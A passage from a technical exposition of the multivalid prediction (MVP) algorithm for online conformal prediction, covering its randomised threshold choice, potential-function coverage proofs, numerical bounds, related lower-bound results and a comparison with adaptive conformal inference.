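MVP therefore plays 0.4975 with probability about 0.40 and 0.5 with probability about 0.60. These probabilities make the two bucket scores cancel:

$$0.399\times(-0.6030)+0.601\times0.4007=-0.2407+0.2407=0.$$

Although bucket 2 has the larger error, the predictor is less likely to choose it, because the round may be another miss, and a further miss does more damage in a bucket that already has too few hits. The predictor chooses each bucket with probability inversely proportional to the size of that bucket's score, so on average the possible damage in one bucket equals the possible repair in the other.

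With the normalised score, the counts matter too. With $\kappa=0.1$ and $\eta$ still at 0.1, the same records give a probability of 0.44 instead of 0.40. In bucket 2, A and B both have 85% coverage. The un-normalised score gives A about twice the weight of B, because A is two hits short and B is one hit short. The normalised score gives B slightly more weight than A.

### Two buckets for almost the same set

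The thresholds 0.4975 and 0.5 give practically identical intervals, so the coin toss between them has almost no effect on what the user sees. It does determine which bucket's record the outcome goes into.

Multiply the round's coverage error $g_t$, which is $0.1$ for a hit and $-0.9$ for a miss, by the score of the bucket that the threshold landed in. The product is positive when the outcome makes an existing error worse and negative when it makes it smaller. Its average over the coin toss depends on where the true label's score $s_t$ falls:

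| Score $s_t$ | With $q_t=0.4975$ | With $q_t=0.5$ | Average of $g_t\times C$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| at most 0.4975 | hit in bucket 2 | hit in bucket 3 | $0.1\times0=0$ |
| above 0.4975, at most 0.5 | miss in bucket 2 | hit in bucket 3 | 0.24 |
| above 0.5 | miss in bucket 2 | miss in bucket 3 | $-0.9\times0=0$ |

An adversary would like a miss to land in bucket 2, which has too few hits, or a hit to land in bucket 3, which has too many. It can choose a score that forces a hit or a miss, but the average effect is zero either way. It gains only if the score falls in the gap between the two thresholds, where the bucket 2 threshold gives a miss and the bucket 3 threshold gives a hit. The smoothness assumption limits the probability of that event to $\rho$. A larger $r$ narrows the gap, and MVP can use a very large $r$ because its running time doesn't depend on $r$.

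If instead the lower bucket overcovers and the upper one undercovers, a score between the two thresholds is a miss for the lower bucket and a hit for the upper one. Both outcomes shrink the coverage errors, so smoothness matters only when the lower bucket undercovers.

### How the threshold moves over time

The rule allows only $2m$ different thresholds: 0, 1, each of the $m-1$ inner boundaries, and a point just below each of those boundaries. With four buckets, these are 0, 0.2475, 0.25, 0.4975, 0.5, 0.7475, 0.75 and 1. The threshold moves when a bucket score changes sign.

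Suppose that in the worked example the scores rise above 0.5 and stay there, and that all further examples belong to both groups. Every round is now a miss. After two misses in bucket 3, its errors have gone from 1 to $-0.8$ in both groups, its score is negative, and the sign change has moved up to 0.75. If the scores fall below 0.25 instead, every round is a hit. Bucket 2's score turns positive only after sixteen hits in that bucket, and the sign change then moves down to 0.25. Most of the difference comes from the 90% target, at which nine hits cancel one miss, and the rest comes from the starting errors.

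Coverage can be right even when the ideal threshold is not among the $2m$ values. In the electricity forecast, the threshold was 0.08. With 20 buckets and $r=100$, the nearby values are 0.0495, 0.05, 0.0995 and 0.1. Suppose 0.08 remains the correct threshold, and MVP has undercovered in bucket 1 and overcovered in bucket 3. Whenever bucket 2 is undercovered, the sign change is at 0.1, and MVP plays 0.0995 or 0.1, which cover too often. Whenever bucket 2 is overcovered, the sign change is at 0.05, and MVP plays 0.0495 or 0.05, which cover too rarely. Bucket 2 contains both 0.05 and 0.0995, so its coverage moves back towards 90% in either case.

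This is mixing on a small scale. Threshold calibration rules out mixing between buckets but permits it within a bucket, where thresholds differ by less than $1/m$. More buckets would reduce the swings in set size but leave fewer rounds in each group-bucket pair.

### Cost per round

The formulas define $n$ and $V$ as sums over all past rounds, but a program can keep them as running totals, storing two numbers per group-bucket pair. With 40 groups and 20 buckets, it stores 1,600 numbers, no matter how many rounds have passed.

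For an example in four of the 40 groups, MVP evaluates four terms for each of 20 buckets, 80 in all, then scans the buckets once for a sign change and draws one random number. When the label arrives, it updates two numbers in each of four group-bucket pairs. The time per round is proportional to the number of buckets, $m$, times the number of groups that contain the example, plus the time needed to identify those groups. Bastani and colleagues describe the computation as comparable to that of split conformal prediction. Training the underlying model takes additional time.

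An example may belong to every group, so the worst-case running time is linear in the number of groups. Gupta and colleagues, whose algorithms have the same dependence, cite a result by Hébert-Johnson and colleagues that some polynomial dependence on the number of groups is unavoidable in general, even for multicalibrating means on a fixed dataset. A family such as all combinations of 30 yes-or-no attributes has over a billion groups, so it is feasible only if each example belongs to few of them and the program can list those directly.

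### The linear program that MVP replaced

The earlier algorithm of Gupta and colleagues, which chooses both endpoints of each interval, follows a strategy that they trace to Fudenberg and Levine's 1999 work on calibration. It starts with a loss that is small only if all coverage errors are small. If the learner knew the adversary's distribution for the coming round, it could choose an interval with the right coverage, and the loss would hardly grow. The minimax theorem for zero-sum games implies that a learner with a good reply to every known distribution also has one randomised choice that works against all distributions, without knowing which one it faces.

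The theorem proves that such a choice exists but doesn't say what it is. To find it, the learner has to solve an optimisation problem in every round. Write $Q(I)$ for the probability of playing interval $I$, and $u(I,D)$ for a bound on the growth of the loss when the learner plays $I$ and the label has distribution $D$. The problem is

$$\min_{Q,\gamma}\ \gamma\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_I Q(I)\,u(I,D)\le\gamma\ \text{ for every allowed } D,\quad \sum_I Q(I)=1,\quad Q(I)\ge0.$$

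This is a linear program with one constraint for each distribution the adversary might choose, so it has infinitely many constraints. Gupta and colleagues reduced them to a finite number, but the program is still exponentially large, so they solve it with the ellipsoid method, which works without listing every constraint. The method keeps an ellipsoid that must contain the solution and tests its centre. If the centre violates a constraint, a subroutine called a separation oracle finds one such constraint. That constraint rules out part of the ellipsoid, and the method continues with a smaller one.

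The procedure runs in polynomial time but is far from practical, because it repeats this search for every new example. Gupta and colleagues named simpler algorithms and experiments as the next steps. Bastani and colleagues describe the algorithm as only of theoretical interest.

Gupta and colleagues had a much simpler solution for predicting means. The optimal random choice has a closed form and involves at most two predictions, which they find from bucket scores like those of MVP. Bastani and colleagues explain informally that this didn't carry over to intervals because intervals have two parameters instead of one. Once a nonconformity score is given, a prediction set again depends on one number, so the buckets form a row. Two thresholds next to a boundary where the bucket scores change sign solve the game, and the algorithm can find them by searching the row instead of solving a linear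 program.

A learner could still use the sign-change rule with two endpoints by fixing the lower one at 0 and applying the rule only to the upper one. The intervals would have the right coverage, but most would be needlessly wide because they would always start at the bottom of the scale. The nonconformity score gives a better one-parameter family, with sets that grow outwards from the model's forecast.

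### The origin of the coin toss

The trick of randomising between neighbours comes from work on calibrated forecasts of yes-or-no events. Foster and Hart (2021), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, give a version simple enough to run by hand, and Bastani and colleagues name it as the ancestor of MVP. A forecaster announces a chance of rain from the grid $0, 1/N, 2/N,\dots,1$. For each forecast $x$, she records the surplus of rainy days,

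$$R(x)=\text{rainy days at }x-x\cdot(\text{days at }x).$$

If some forecast $c$ has surplus $R(c)=0$, the predictor announces it. Otherwise, the predictor finds neighbouring forecasts $c_1<c_2$ with $R(c_1)>0>R(c_2)$ and chooses between them at random, with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$ that satisfy $p_1R(c_1)+p_2R(c_2)=0$.

Suppose it rained on 14 of 20 days with a forecast of 60% and on 13 of 20 days with a forecast of 70%. The surpluses of rainy days are $14-12=2$ and $13-14=-1$, so the forecaster announces 60% with probability 1/3 and 70% with probability 2/3. As in MVP, the relevant quantity is the old error times the new one. If it rains, its average over the two forecasts is $\tfrac13\times2\times0.4-\tfrac23\times1\times0.3=0.067$. If it stays dry, the average is $-\tfrac13\times2\times0.6+\tfrac23\times1\times0.7=0.067$ as well. A finer grid of forecasts makes this average smaller.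 This method, which Foster and Hart call forecast-hedging, keeps the forecaster's past record from getting much worse. They remark that it involves no actual prediction of the weather.

Unlike this procedure, MVP combines several groups and weights errors exponentially instead of using them as they are. MVP also needs the two cases without a sign change. In the weather problem, a forecast of 0% can never have a negative surplus and a forecast of 100% can never have a positive one, so the values at the ends of the grid allow a sign change. MVP's lowest bucket, however, contains thresholds up to almost $1/m$ and may well have overcovered. The small leftover error comes from the distance between the two forecasts in the weather problem and from the chance that a score falls between the two thresholds in MVP, which is why only MVP needs smoothness.

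Foster and Hart call a procedure almost deterministic if, after any history, all the forecasts it might make are close together. They credit the idea to Foster in 1999 and to Kakade and Foster in 2008. MVP is almost deterministic in this sense when $r$ is large, since its two candidates are $1/(rm)$ apart.

### Why some randomness is necessary

Dawid in 1982 and Oakes in 1985 showed that a forecaster who never randomises cannot be calibrated against every sequence. In Foster and Hart's example, it rains exactly on the days when the forecast is below 50%, so every forecast is off by at least 50 percentage points.

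The same construction defeats a deterministic choice of thresholds, even under the smoothness assumption. The example again uses four buckets and $r=100$. If the next threshold $q_t$ is below 0.75, the adversary draws the score uniformly from the interval of length 0.25 just above it. If $q_t$ is 0.75 or more, the adversary draws the score uniformly from 0 to 0.25. Any interval one grid step long has probability at most 0.01, so the distributions are smooth with $\rho=0.01$. Coverage is 0% in the three lower buckets and 100% in the highest one, so every bucket the learner uses misses 90% by at least 10 percentage points.

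This adversary has to know the bucket in advance. Against MVP, it knows both candidate thresholds and their probabilities, but not which one MVP will use. If the candidates are 0.7475 and 0.75, any score above 0.75 is a miss for both and any score below 0.7475 is a hit for both, so the adversary can no longer cause only misses in one bucket and only hits in the other.

The predictor needs randomness because the buckets have sharp edges. Foster and Hart also study a weaker condition, continuous calibration, in which a forecast near an edge counts partly towards one bucket and partly towards the next, in shares that change gradually as the forecast moves. A deterministic forecaster can meet this condition, and her forecasts stay calibrated even if they become known before the outcome is settled. Foster and Hart call this second property leakiness.

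MVP's coverage guarantee does not hold if the adversary can choose the label after seeing the drawn threshold. The adversary could then cause a miss when the threshold is 0.7475 and a hit when it is 0.75. A utility that publishes its demand interval a day ahead is therefore outside the protocol if customers may adjust their consumption in response.

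## Why the guarantee holds and how fast coverage converges

Within a single round, MVP's coin toss makes the product of the old error and the new one close to zero on average. To extend this to a guarantee for $T$ rounds, the proof tracks a potential, a number that is large whenever any group-bucket pair has a large error, and shows that it grows slowly. The argument is shortest for the un-normalised bucket score. Bastani and colleagues state that result in a remark and leave out the steps, which can be filled in with the inequalities from their longer proof.

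### The potential and its growth in one round

The potential after round $t$ is

$$L_t=\sum_{G\in\mathcal{G}}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big(e^{\eta V_{G,i}}+e^{-\eta V_{G,i}}\Big),$$

where $V_{G,i}$ is the signed coverage error of the pair after that round. A pair with no error contributes 2, and the contribution grows exponentially with an error of either sign. Before the first round $L_0=2|\mathcal{G}|m$, where $|\mathcal{G}|$ is the number of groups. With 20 groups and 40 buckets there are 800 pairs and $L_0=1{,}600$.

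Round $t$ changes only the pairs that contain it, and there $V$ becomes $V+g_t$, where $g_t$ is $\delta$ for a hit and $-(1-\delta)$ for a miss. For $|x|\le\tfrac12$ we have $e^x\le1+x+2x^2$. Applying this to $x=\eta g_t$ and $x=-\eta g_t$, and using $|g_t|\le1$, bounds the growth of one pair's contribution by

$$\eta g_t\Big(e^{\eta V}-e^{-\eta V}\Big)+2\eta^2\Big(e^{\eta V}+e^{-\eta V}\Big).$$

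Now add this up over the groups that contain $x_t$, in the bucket $j$ where the threshold landed. The first brackets add up to the bucket score $C_j(x_t)$. The second brackets are part of the old potential, so their sum is at most $L_{t-1}$. Therefore

$$L_t\le L_{t-1}+\eta\,g_t\,C_j(x_t)+2\eta^2L_{t-1}.$$

The formula for the bucket score comes from the potential. Up to the factor $\eta$, the score is the rate at which the potential changes as the errors in that bucket change.

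### What the coin toss removes

With a suitable $\eta$ of 0.0136 (derived below), the middle term could raise the potential by about 1% in a single round, and an adversary who did this for 20,000 rounds in a row would make any bound useless. The last term adds only 0.037% per round.

Fix the history, the features $x_t$ and the adversary's score distribution. The toss is independent of the score, because the adversary moved first. The claim is that

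$$\mathbb{E}\big[g_t\,C_j(x_t)\big]\le\rho L_{t-1},$$

and there are three cases to check.

- If every bucket score is negative, MVP plays 1 and is certain of a hit. The product is $\delta C_m$, which is negative.
- If every bucket score is positive, MVP plays 0. Smoothness limits the probability of a hit to $\rho$, so the average of $g_t$ is at most $\rho$ and the average product is at most $\rho C_1\le\rho L_{t-1}$.
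- Otherwise MVP tosses between two thresholds on either side of a bucket boundary. Write $h$ for the coverage probability at the lower threshold and $h'$ for that at the upper one. The average product is

$$p_tC_{i^*}\big(h-(1-\delta)\big)+(1-p_t)C_{i^*+1}\big(h'-(1-\delta)\big).$$

MVP chose $p_t$ so that $p_tC_{i^*}+(1-p_t)C_{i^*+1}=0$. Everything common to the two brackets therefore cancels, including the target, and what remains is

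$$(1-p_t)\,C_{i^*+1}\,(h'-h).$$

The difference $h'-h$ is the probability that the score falls in the gap between the thresholds, which is at most $\rho$ by smoothness. The expression is therefore at most zero if the upper bucket has undercovered, and at most $\rho C_{i^*+1}\le\rho L_{t-1}$ if it has overcovered.

In the worked example with four buckets and two groups, $(1-p_t)C_{i^*+1}$ was 0.24. With $\rho=0.01$, the true average is at most 0.0024, while $\rho L_{t-1}$ is at least 0.16 because each of the eight bucket-group pairs contributes at least 2 to $L_{t-1}$. The claimed bound is therefore loose, but $\rho$ can usually be made small enough that this doesn't matter.

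### From one round to $T$ rounds

Putting the two bounds together, the expected potential grows by a factor of at most $1+\eta\rho+2\eta^2$ per round, whatever has happened before. Since $1+x\le e^x$, after $T$ rounds

$$\mathbb{E}[L_T]\le2|\mathcal{G}|m\,e^{\eta\rho T+2\eta^2T}.$$

The pair with the largest error contributes at least $e^{\eta\max|V|}$ to $L_T$. The exponential function is convex, so Jensen's inequality gives $e^{\eta\mathbb{E}[\max|V|]}\le\mathbb{E}[L_T]$. Taking logarithms and dividing by $\eta$,

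$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{G,i}|V_{G,i}|\Big]\le\frac{\ln(2|\mathcal{G}|m)}{\eta}+2\eta T+\rho T.$$

A small $\eta$ makes the first term large and a large $\eta$ the second. They are equal at $\eta=\sqrt{\ln(2|\mathcal{G}|m)/(2T)}$, which gives

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{G,i}|V_{G,i}|\Big]\le2\sqrt{2T\ln(2|\mathcal{G}|m)}+\rho T.$$

The coverage error of a pair with $n$ rounds is $|V|/n$, so it is of order

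$$\frac{\sqrt{T\log(|\mathcal{G}|m)}}{n}+\frac{\rho T}{n}.$$

Bastani and colleagues write the last term as $\rho$. The steps above give $\rho T/n$, which equals $\rho$ only for a pair that contains all the rounds. For continuous scores the difference is harmless, because a large $r$ makes $\rho T$ small and has no downside for MVP. For example, with noise of at most 0.001, 40 buckets and 20,000 rounds, $r=250{,}000$ reduces $\rho T$ to 1. For discrete scores $\rho$ cannot be made arbitrarily small, so the term remains.

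The same potential also bounds the errors in a single run. By Markov's inequality, $L_T$ exceeds 100 times its expectation with probability at most 1%. So with probability at least 99%, every error satisfies the bound with $\ln(100)/\eta$ added.

### The bound in numbers

With 20 groups, 40 buckets and $T=20{,}000$, and leaving out $\rho$, $\eta$ is 0.0136 and the expected potential ends at no more than $1{,}600^2$, about 2.56 million. A single pair with an error of 1,087 would contribute that much by itself, so the bound on $|V|$ is about 1,090 hits.

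For a pair that contains every round, the bound allows a coverage error of 0.054, or about five percentage points. For a pair with 500 rounds, it allows an error of 2.2, which is uninformative because coverage can't be more than 0.9 below a 90% target. The bound becomes informative only when a pair has more than about 1,200 rounds.

The bound grows slowly with the number of groups, because that number appears inside a logarithm. Going from 20 groups to 40 raises the bound from 1,087 to 1,136, and a million groups would raise it to about 1,710.

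Gupta and colleagues had already obtained a bound of the same form for prediction intervals, with a coverage error of order $\sqrt{T}/n$ up to logarithmic factors. This rate is good for pairs that hold a fixed share of the rounds but poor for small pairs. For example, with $T=20{,}000$ and $n=500$, $\sqrt{T}/n$ is 0.28, whereas $1/\sqrt{n}$ is 0.045.

### What normalisation changes

The weakness comes from the last term of the growth bound. The factor $2\eta^2$ applies in every round, so the bound includes $T$ rounds of growth even for a pair that took part in only 500. The normalised version replaces $V$ in the potential with $V/f(n)$, the ratio used in the normalised bucket score.

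One more step then shifts a pair's ratio by roughly $1/f(n)$ instead of 1, and the second-order growth of its contribution shrinks from $2\eta^2$ to $2\eta^2/f(n)^2$ times its size. (The count in the denominator also goes up by one in that round, but this can only make the ratio smaller.)

A pair passes through each count $0,1,2,\dots$ at most once. Over the whole game its growth factors therefore add up to at most $2\eta^2K$, where

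$$K=\sum_{n=0}^{\infty}\frac{1}{f(n)^2}=\sum_{n=0}^{\infty}\frac{1}{(n+1)\log^{1+\kappa}(n+2)}.$$

$f$ has to grow slightly faster than $\sqrt{n}$ because with $f(n)=\sqrt{n+1}$ the sum would be the harmonic series, which diverges. The logarithmic factor makes the sum converge, but slowly. For $\kappa=0.1$, $K$ is about 12. This term no longer depends on the number of rounds $T$, and neither does the best $\eta$, so the user doesn't need to know $T$ in advance.

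The coin toss works as before, using the normalised bucket scores. However, the growth factor now depends on which pairs the round touches, so the proof multiplies the factors along a single run and takes logarithms before averaging over the randomness.

The result is Theorem 3.1 of Bastani and colleagues. With $\eta=\sqrt{\ln(|\mathcal{G}|m)/(2K|\mathcal{G}|m)}$ and against any $(\rho,rm)$-smooth adversary,

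$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{G,i}\frac{|V_{G,i}|}{f(n_{G,i})}\right]\le c\sqrt{K|\mathcal{G}|m\ln(|\mathcal{G}|m)}+\rho T.$$

Multiplying by $f(n)/n$ turns this into a coverage error of order

$$\sqrt{|\mathcal{G}|m\log(|\mathcal{G}|m)}\times\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}},$$

up to powers of $\log n$ and the $\rho$ term. The expectation is over the randomness of the learner and the adversary, and the maximum over pairs is inside it, so the bound covers all pairs at once. For a single run, Markov's inequality gives ten times the bound with probability at least 90%.

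The constant $c$ is in some doubt. The preprint prints $\sqrt4$, and so does the conference version by Bastani and colleagues. The last step of the preprint's proof, however, bounds the expectation by

$$\frac{\ln(2|\mathcal{G}|m)}{\eta}+2\eta|\mathcal{G}|mK+\rho T,$$

and putting in the stated $\eta$ gives $\sqrt8$, plus a small remainder from the 2 inside the logarithm. For 800 pairs and $\kappa=0.1$ the printed formula comes to about 505 and the line above it to about 750. The order of the bound isn't affected.

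### How far the theorem explains practice

With the same 20 groups, 40 buckets and 20,000 rounds, $f(20{,}000)/20{,}000$ is about 0.025. Even for a pair that contains every round, the theorem allows a coverage error of about 13 with the printed constant and 19 with the other one. Both are far above 1, so at this scale the normalised bound rules out no coverage error for any pair. No other value of $\kappa$ brings the bound below 10. A pair would need several billion rounds before the bound fell to 0.05.

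The normalised bound has the better rate for small pairs, but with these settings it becomes both informative and tighter than the un-normalised bound only when $T$ is in the hundreds of billions. It is also more sensitive to $\rho$. For a pair that contains every round, the $\rho$ term stays at $\rho$ in the un-normalised bound, but in the normalised bound (Theorem 3.1) it is $\rho f(T)$, which grows slightly faster than $\rho\sqrt{T}$.

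Most of the looseness comes from the step in the normalised proof that bounds the second-order growth, where each pair's contribution to the potential is replaced by the whole potential. If the 800 pairs contributed about equally, this would overstate the growth 800-fold. The replacement is the source of the factor $|\mathcal{G}|m$ under the root, which Bastani and colleagues believe is an artifact of their analysis. Removing that factor alone wouldn't explain good coverage in practice, because with the same $K$ and a constant of $\sqrt8$, the bound for a pair with all 20,000 rounds would still be about 0.6.

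The un-normalised proof has less slack. The inequality $e^x\le1+x+x^2$ also holds in the range needed and reduces 1,087 to 768. The proof also replaces $g_t^2$ by 1, but on steady data with coverage near 90%, $g_t^2$ averages $0.9\times0.01+0.1\times0.81=0.09$. Using that average instead of 1 and retuning $\eta$ reduces the figure to about 230, or just over one percentage point for a pair with all the rounds. This is an estimate, not a guarantee, because an adversary can force runs of misses, in which $g_t^2$ is 0.81.

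The theory explains why the guarantee holds for any order of the data, why MVP's errors vanish in the long run on every pair that keeps receiving a fixed share of the rounds, and why adding groups weakens the un-normalised guarantee so little. It doesn't explain accurate coverage on a pair with a few hundred rounds. If an experiment shows such coverage, the evidence comes from the experiment alone and applies to the data tried, not the worst case.

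### Whether $1/\sqrt{n}$ is the best possible rate

Bastani and colleagues call the rate $1/\sqrt{n}$ the best possible for threshold-calibrated coverage because chance fluctuation remains even when every set has exactly a 90% chance of covering. This doesn't prove a lower bound, which would have to hold for every learner. A learner whose sets don't all have exactly that chance of covering can do better.

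Suppose the scores are uniform between 0 and 1, the target is 90%, and there are 15 buckets and a single group containing everyone. Bucket 14 runs from 0.867 to 0.933. The exact learner always plays 0.9, and after 10,000 rounds the standard deviation of its $V$ is 30 hits. A second learner plays 0.87 when $V$ is positive and 0.93 otherwise. Both values are in bucket 14, and switching between them moves $V$ towards zero by an average of 0.03 per round. The second learner's typical error settles at about 1.5 hits however long the game lasts, so its coverage error shrinks like $1/n$. ACI makes a similar correction without knowing the distribution, and its marginal error falls like $1/T$.

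The definition permits this because it only looks at the average within a bucket. A fair comparison with formal lower bounds therefore depends on what they penalise. The recent ones mostly concern mean forecasts, and they measure

$$\sum_v\Big|\sum_{t:\;x_t\in G,\;p_t=v}(p_t-y_t)\Big|,$$

the total calibration error over all the forecasts $v$ that the learner used, for the worst group. The counterpart for coverage is $\sum_i|V_{G,i}|$. Divided by $T$, it is the average coverage error of the group's buckets, weighted by their rounds.

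For means, *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) proves that this total must be of order $T^{2/3}$, which matches the known algorithms up to logarithmic factors. In the hard case, the feature is a number $x$ that cycles through a grid of about $T^{1/3}$ values between 1/4 and 3/4, and the label is 1 with probability $x$. The learner can therefore read the right forecast from the feature, but it still cannot avoid error across three groups of rounds: those where the forecast is clearly above $x$, clearly below $x$, or close to $x$. Forecasts that stray from $x$ build up bias in one of the first two groups, while those that stay close build up noise in the third.

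The paper also shows that a learner can't avoid the noise by using past noise to choose which rounds count as close. In general, if a learner selects rounds before seeing their outcomes, and selects a constant fraction of $L$ rounds on average, the noise on the selected rounds still has expected size of order $\sqrt{L}$. This result does apply to coverage. If a learner's every threshold has exactly 90% coverage, its errors $g_t$ have mean zero and variance 0.09, and it can't make them cancel by choosing which bucket to record them in. This strengthens the remark by Bastani and colleagues about the exact learner.

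The rest doesn't carry over to multivalid coverage as defined here. The three groups depend on the forecast, while the groups in $\mathcal{G}$ depend only on the features. The paper has a second construction whose groups depend only on the features, with a number of groups that grows like $\log^3T$, but it too is for means. For a fixed number of such groups, the lower bound fails even for means, because the learner can run a separate copy of a marginal calibration algorithm for each combination of memberships, and Dagan and colleagues have shown that marginal calibration is possible at a rate slightly better than $T^{2/3}$. A more basic difference is that the error measure for means records the error when a forecast is off by 0.03, whereas in the example with 15 buckets, a threshold with 93% coverage is offset later by one with 87%, so the pair's record shows no error.

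The lower bound in *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) does cover quantiles of distributions with bounded density, but it concerns the batch setting, where the learner sees independent draws from one distribution and then fixes a predictor. The learner needs on the order of $a^{-3}$ examples, up to logarithmic factors, to reach an average calibration error of $a$ when the family of groups may grow as $a$ shrinks. If the family has a fixed size, on the order of $a^{-2}$ is enough. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, an error of one percentage point takes a million examples with a growing family and 10,000 with a fixed one. The calibration error is again summed over exact predicted values rather than fixed-width buckets, so errors within a bucket can't offset each other as they can for MVP. A follow-up, *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties*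 (2026), raises the exponent from 3 to 4 when the learner must predict both a quantile and the mean of the outcomes beyond it.

None of these results is an online lower bound for coverage on a fixed grid of buckets. In *Efficient Swap Multicalibration of Elicitable Properties*, Hu, Luo and colleagues (2025) describe matching lower bounds for online calibration of general properties, including quantiles, as wide open. The evidence supports only the claim that a learner with exactly correct coverage has a noise level of $1/\sqrt{n}$ and that MVP's theorem reaches the same power of $n$.

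### Better upper bounds since 2022

*Improved and Oracle-Efficient Online $\ell_1$-Multicalibration* (Ghuge, Muthukumar and Singla, 2025) reduces the average error for means to order $T^{-1/3}$, or $T^{-1/4}$ for a version that calls an optimisation routine instead of listing every group. These rates don't automatically apply to coverage.

The work of Hu and colleagues applies to any property that minimises an expected loss. For a quantile, the loss is the pinball loss, and the error they control is its gradient $g_t$. Their basic algorithm closely resembles MVP. It sets up one "expert" for each combination of group, bucket and sign of the error, and a standard online learning routine weights each expert by how large that error has been. Adding the signed weights gives a score for each bucket, and the algorithm then randomises where the score changes sign, as MVP does. With plain exponential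 weights, this score would be MVP's un-normalised bucket score, up to scaling. The better rate comes from using a routine that adapts to how often each bucket is used.

Suppose the probability that a score is at most $q$ changes by no more than $\lambda$ per unit of $q$, which is a Lipschitz version of smoothness. Then with probability at least $1-\beta$, the error in every group and bucket is at most of order

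$$\sqrt{n_i\log\frac{|\mathcal{G}|m}{\beta}}+\log\frac{|\mathcal{G}|m}{\beta}+\frac{\lambda n_i}{m},$$

leaving out further logarithmic factors. Here $n_i$ is the number of rounds in bucket $i$. The last term is a rounding error. It appears because the algorithm draws a threshold and then publishes the bucket's end point in its place. Under the definition of Bastani and colleagues it could publish the drawn threshold, and the part of the proof that deals with drawn thresholds has no such term.

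This bound is close to the one Bastani and colleagues conjectured for MVP. It grows with the square root of the number of rounds and depends on the number of pairs only through a logarithm. It also holds with high probability instead of in expectation. With all constants set to 1 and $\beta$ ignored, the first term for 800 pairs is 366 hits for a bucket with 20,000 rounds and 58 for one with 500, or errors of about 0.02 and 0.12. The real constants are surely larger.

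The count $n_i$ includes every round in the bucket, not just the group's, which makes the bound looser for small groups. If a group has 500 of a bucket's 5,000 rounds, the first term gives 183 hits, or 0.37 of the group's rounds, compared with 0.12 if $n_i$ counted only that group. The routine's guarantee depends on each expert's squared gains, which are zero in rounds outside the expert's group, so the same steps seem to allow a bound that uses the group's own count, though Hu and colleagues don't state one.

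This algorithm is called inefficient because it goes through every group in every round, as MVP does in the worst case. With 800 pairs it uses 1,600 experts, which is manageable. A second algorithm replaces the list of groups with an online learning subroutine and can handle infinite families, such as bounded linear functions of the features.

### Choosing the number of buckets

For mean forecasts, the theory suggests choosing $m$ to balance two sources of error. Rounding each forecast to one of $m$ values adds up to $1/m$ per round, or $T/m$ over $T$ rounds. Noise adds about $\sqrt{T/m}$ for each value if all $m$ are used equally often, or $\sqrt{mT}$ in total. The two totals are equal at $m=T^{1/3}$, which gives the rate $T^{2/3}$. For 20,000 rounds, this is about 27 values. The same balance applies to a threshold method that publishes one fixed value per bucket, as Hu and colleagues do,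 with $\lambda T/m$ as the rounding error.

MVP's definition includes no penalty for rounding, so its bounds give no reason to choose a large $m$. The table uses the un-normalised bound for 20 groups and 20,000 rounds, without the $\rho$ term. The last two columns are for a pair with an equal share of the rounds, $T/m$.

| Buckets $m$ | Bound on $\lvert V\rvert$ | Error allowed, all rounds in one pair | Error allowed, $T/m$ rounds | Chance fluctuation, $T/m$ rounds |
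|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 921 | 0.046 | 0.23 | 0.005 |
| 10 | 979 | 0.049 | 0.49 | 0.007 |
| 20 | 1,034 | 0.052 | 1.03 | 0.009 |
| 40 | 1,087 | 0.054 | 2.17 | 0.013 |

Splitting the range into more buckets hardly changes the bound on $|V|$, but it weakens the guarantee by leaving fewer rounds in each pair. This effect is small if the thresholds stay in one or two buckets regardless of $m$, as they may on steady data.

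Using more buckets limits how much the thresholds within each bucket can vary. With $m=1$ there is no limit. With five buckets, MVP may still alternate between thresholds almost 0.2 apart in the same bucket, so the widths of intervals around a forecast can differ by almost 0.4 on a 0-to-1 scale. With 40 buckets, the thresholds differ by less than 0.025. A user therefore has to decide how much variation in set size is tolerable, then check that the buckets in use will receive enough rounds from the smallest group that matters.

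## How adaptive conformal inference differs

ACI keeps a single number, whereas MVP keeps a record for every group-bucket pair. ACI is designed only for marginal coverage, which it reaches faster than MVP and without a smoothness assumption or randomness, but it has no guarantees for groups or individual thresholds. Bastani and colleagues compared the two methods in three experiments, and the most striking result depends on a detail of how ACI sets its threshold.

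### One number and a short proof

ACI does not store a threshold. It stores a quantile level $u_t$, which usually starts at the target $1-\delta$, and in each round it takes the $u_t$-quantile of a window of past scores as the threshold $q_t$. If the level is above 1, the set contains every label. If it is below 0, the set is empty. After seeing the score, ACI moves the level against the round's coverage error $g_t$:

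$$u_{t+1}=u_t-\gamma g_t.$$

Gibbs and Candès write the same rule in terms of the miss level $1-u_t$ and use a step size of $\gamma=0.005$ in their experiments. With a 90% target, a miss then raises $u_t$ by 0.0045 and a hit lowers it by 0.0005.

The coverage proof has two steps. The first shows that the level always stays between $-\gamma$ and $1+\gamma$. Whenever the level is above 1, the full set guarantees a hit, and the level falls. The level can therefore only rise above 1 from a value of 1 or below, and each update changes it by at most $\gamma$. The same argument applies below 0, where the empty set guarantees a miss and the level rises.

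Second, adding up the updates over $T$ rounds cancels all the intermediate levels and leaves

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}g_t=\frac{u_1-u_{T+1}}{\gamma}.$$

The left side is the total coverage error in hits. Dividing by $T$ and using the limits on the level gives

$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}[s_t\le q_t]-(1-\delta)\right|\le\frac{\max\{u_1,1-u_1\}+\gamma}{\gamma T}.$$

The stock series in the experiments below has length $T=5{,}283$. With $u_1=0.9$ and $\gamma=0.005$, the bound is $0.905/26.4$, or about 0.034. Multiplied by $T$, the bound is 181 hits, and this product does not grow with $T$.

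The bound is much tighter on undercoverage than on overcoverage. The level can rise only about 0.1 above its starting point, so the number of misses can exceed the intended 10% of rounds by at most 21. Coverage over 5,283 rounds therefore cannot fall below 89.6%, although it can rise to 93.4%.

The bound holds in every run, not just on average, even if the adversary sees the threshold before choosing the label. The utility that publishes its demand interval a day ahead can therefore use ACI, although MVP's guarantee doesn't cover that case.

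### Later sets make up for earlier misses

The exact learner's sets each have a 90% chance of covering the outcome, and its total error has a standard deviation of 22 hits after 5,283 rounds and 300 after a million. The maximum total error allowed for ACI stays at 181 hits, so after about 364,000 rounds it is smaller than the exact learner's standard deviation.

The actual error is often far smaller than the bound because it depends only on where the level starts and ends. If the level starts at 0.90 and ends at 0.92, the run has four more misses than the target allows, whether it lasts a thousand rounds or a million.

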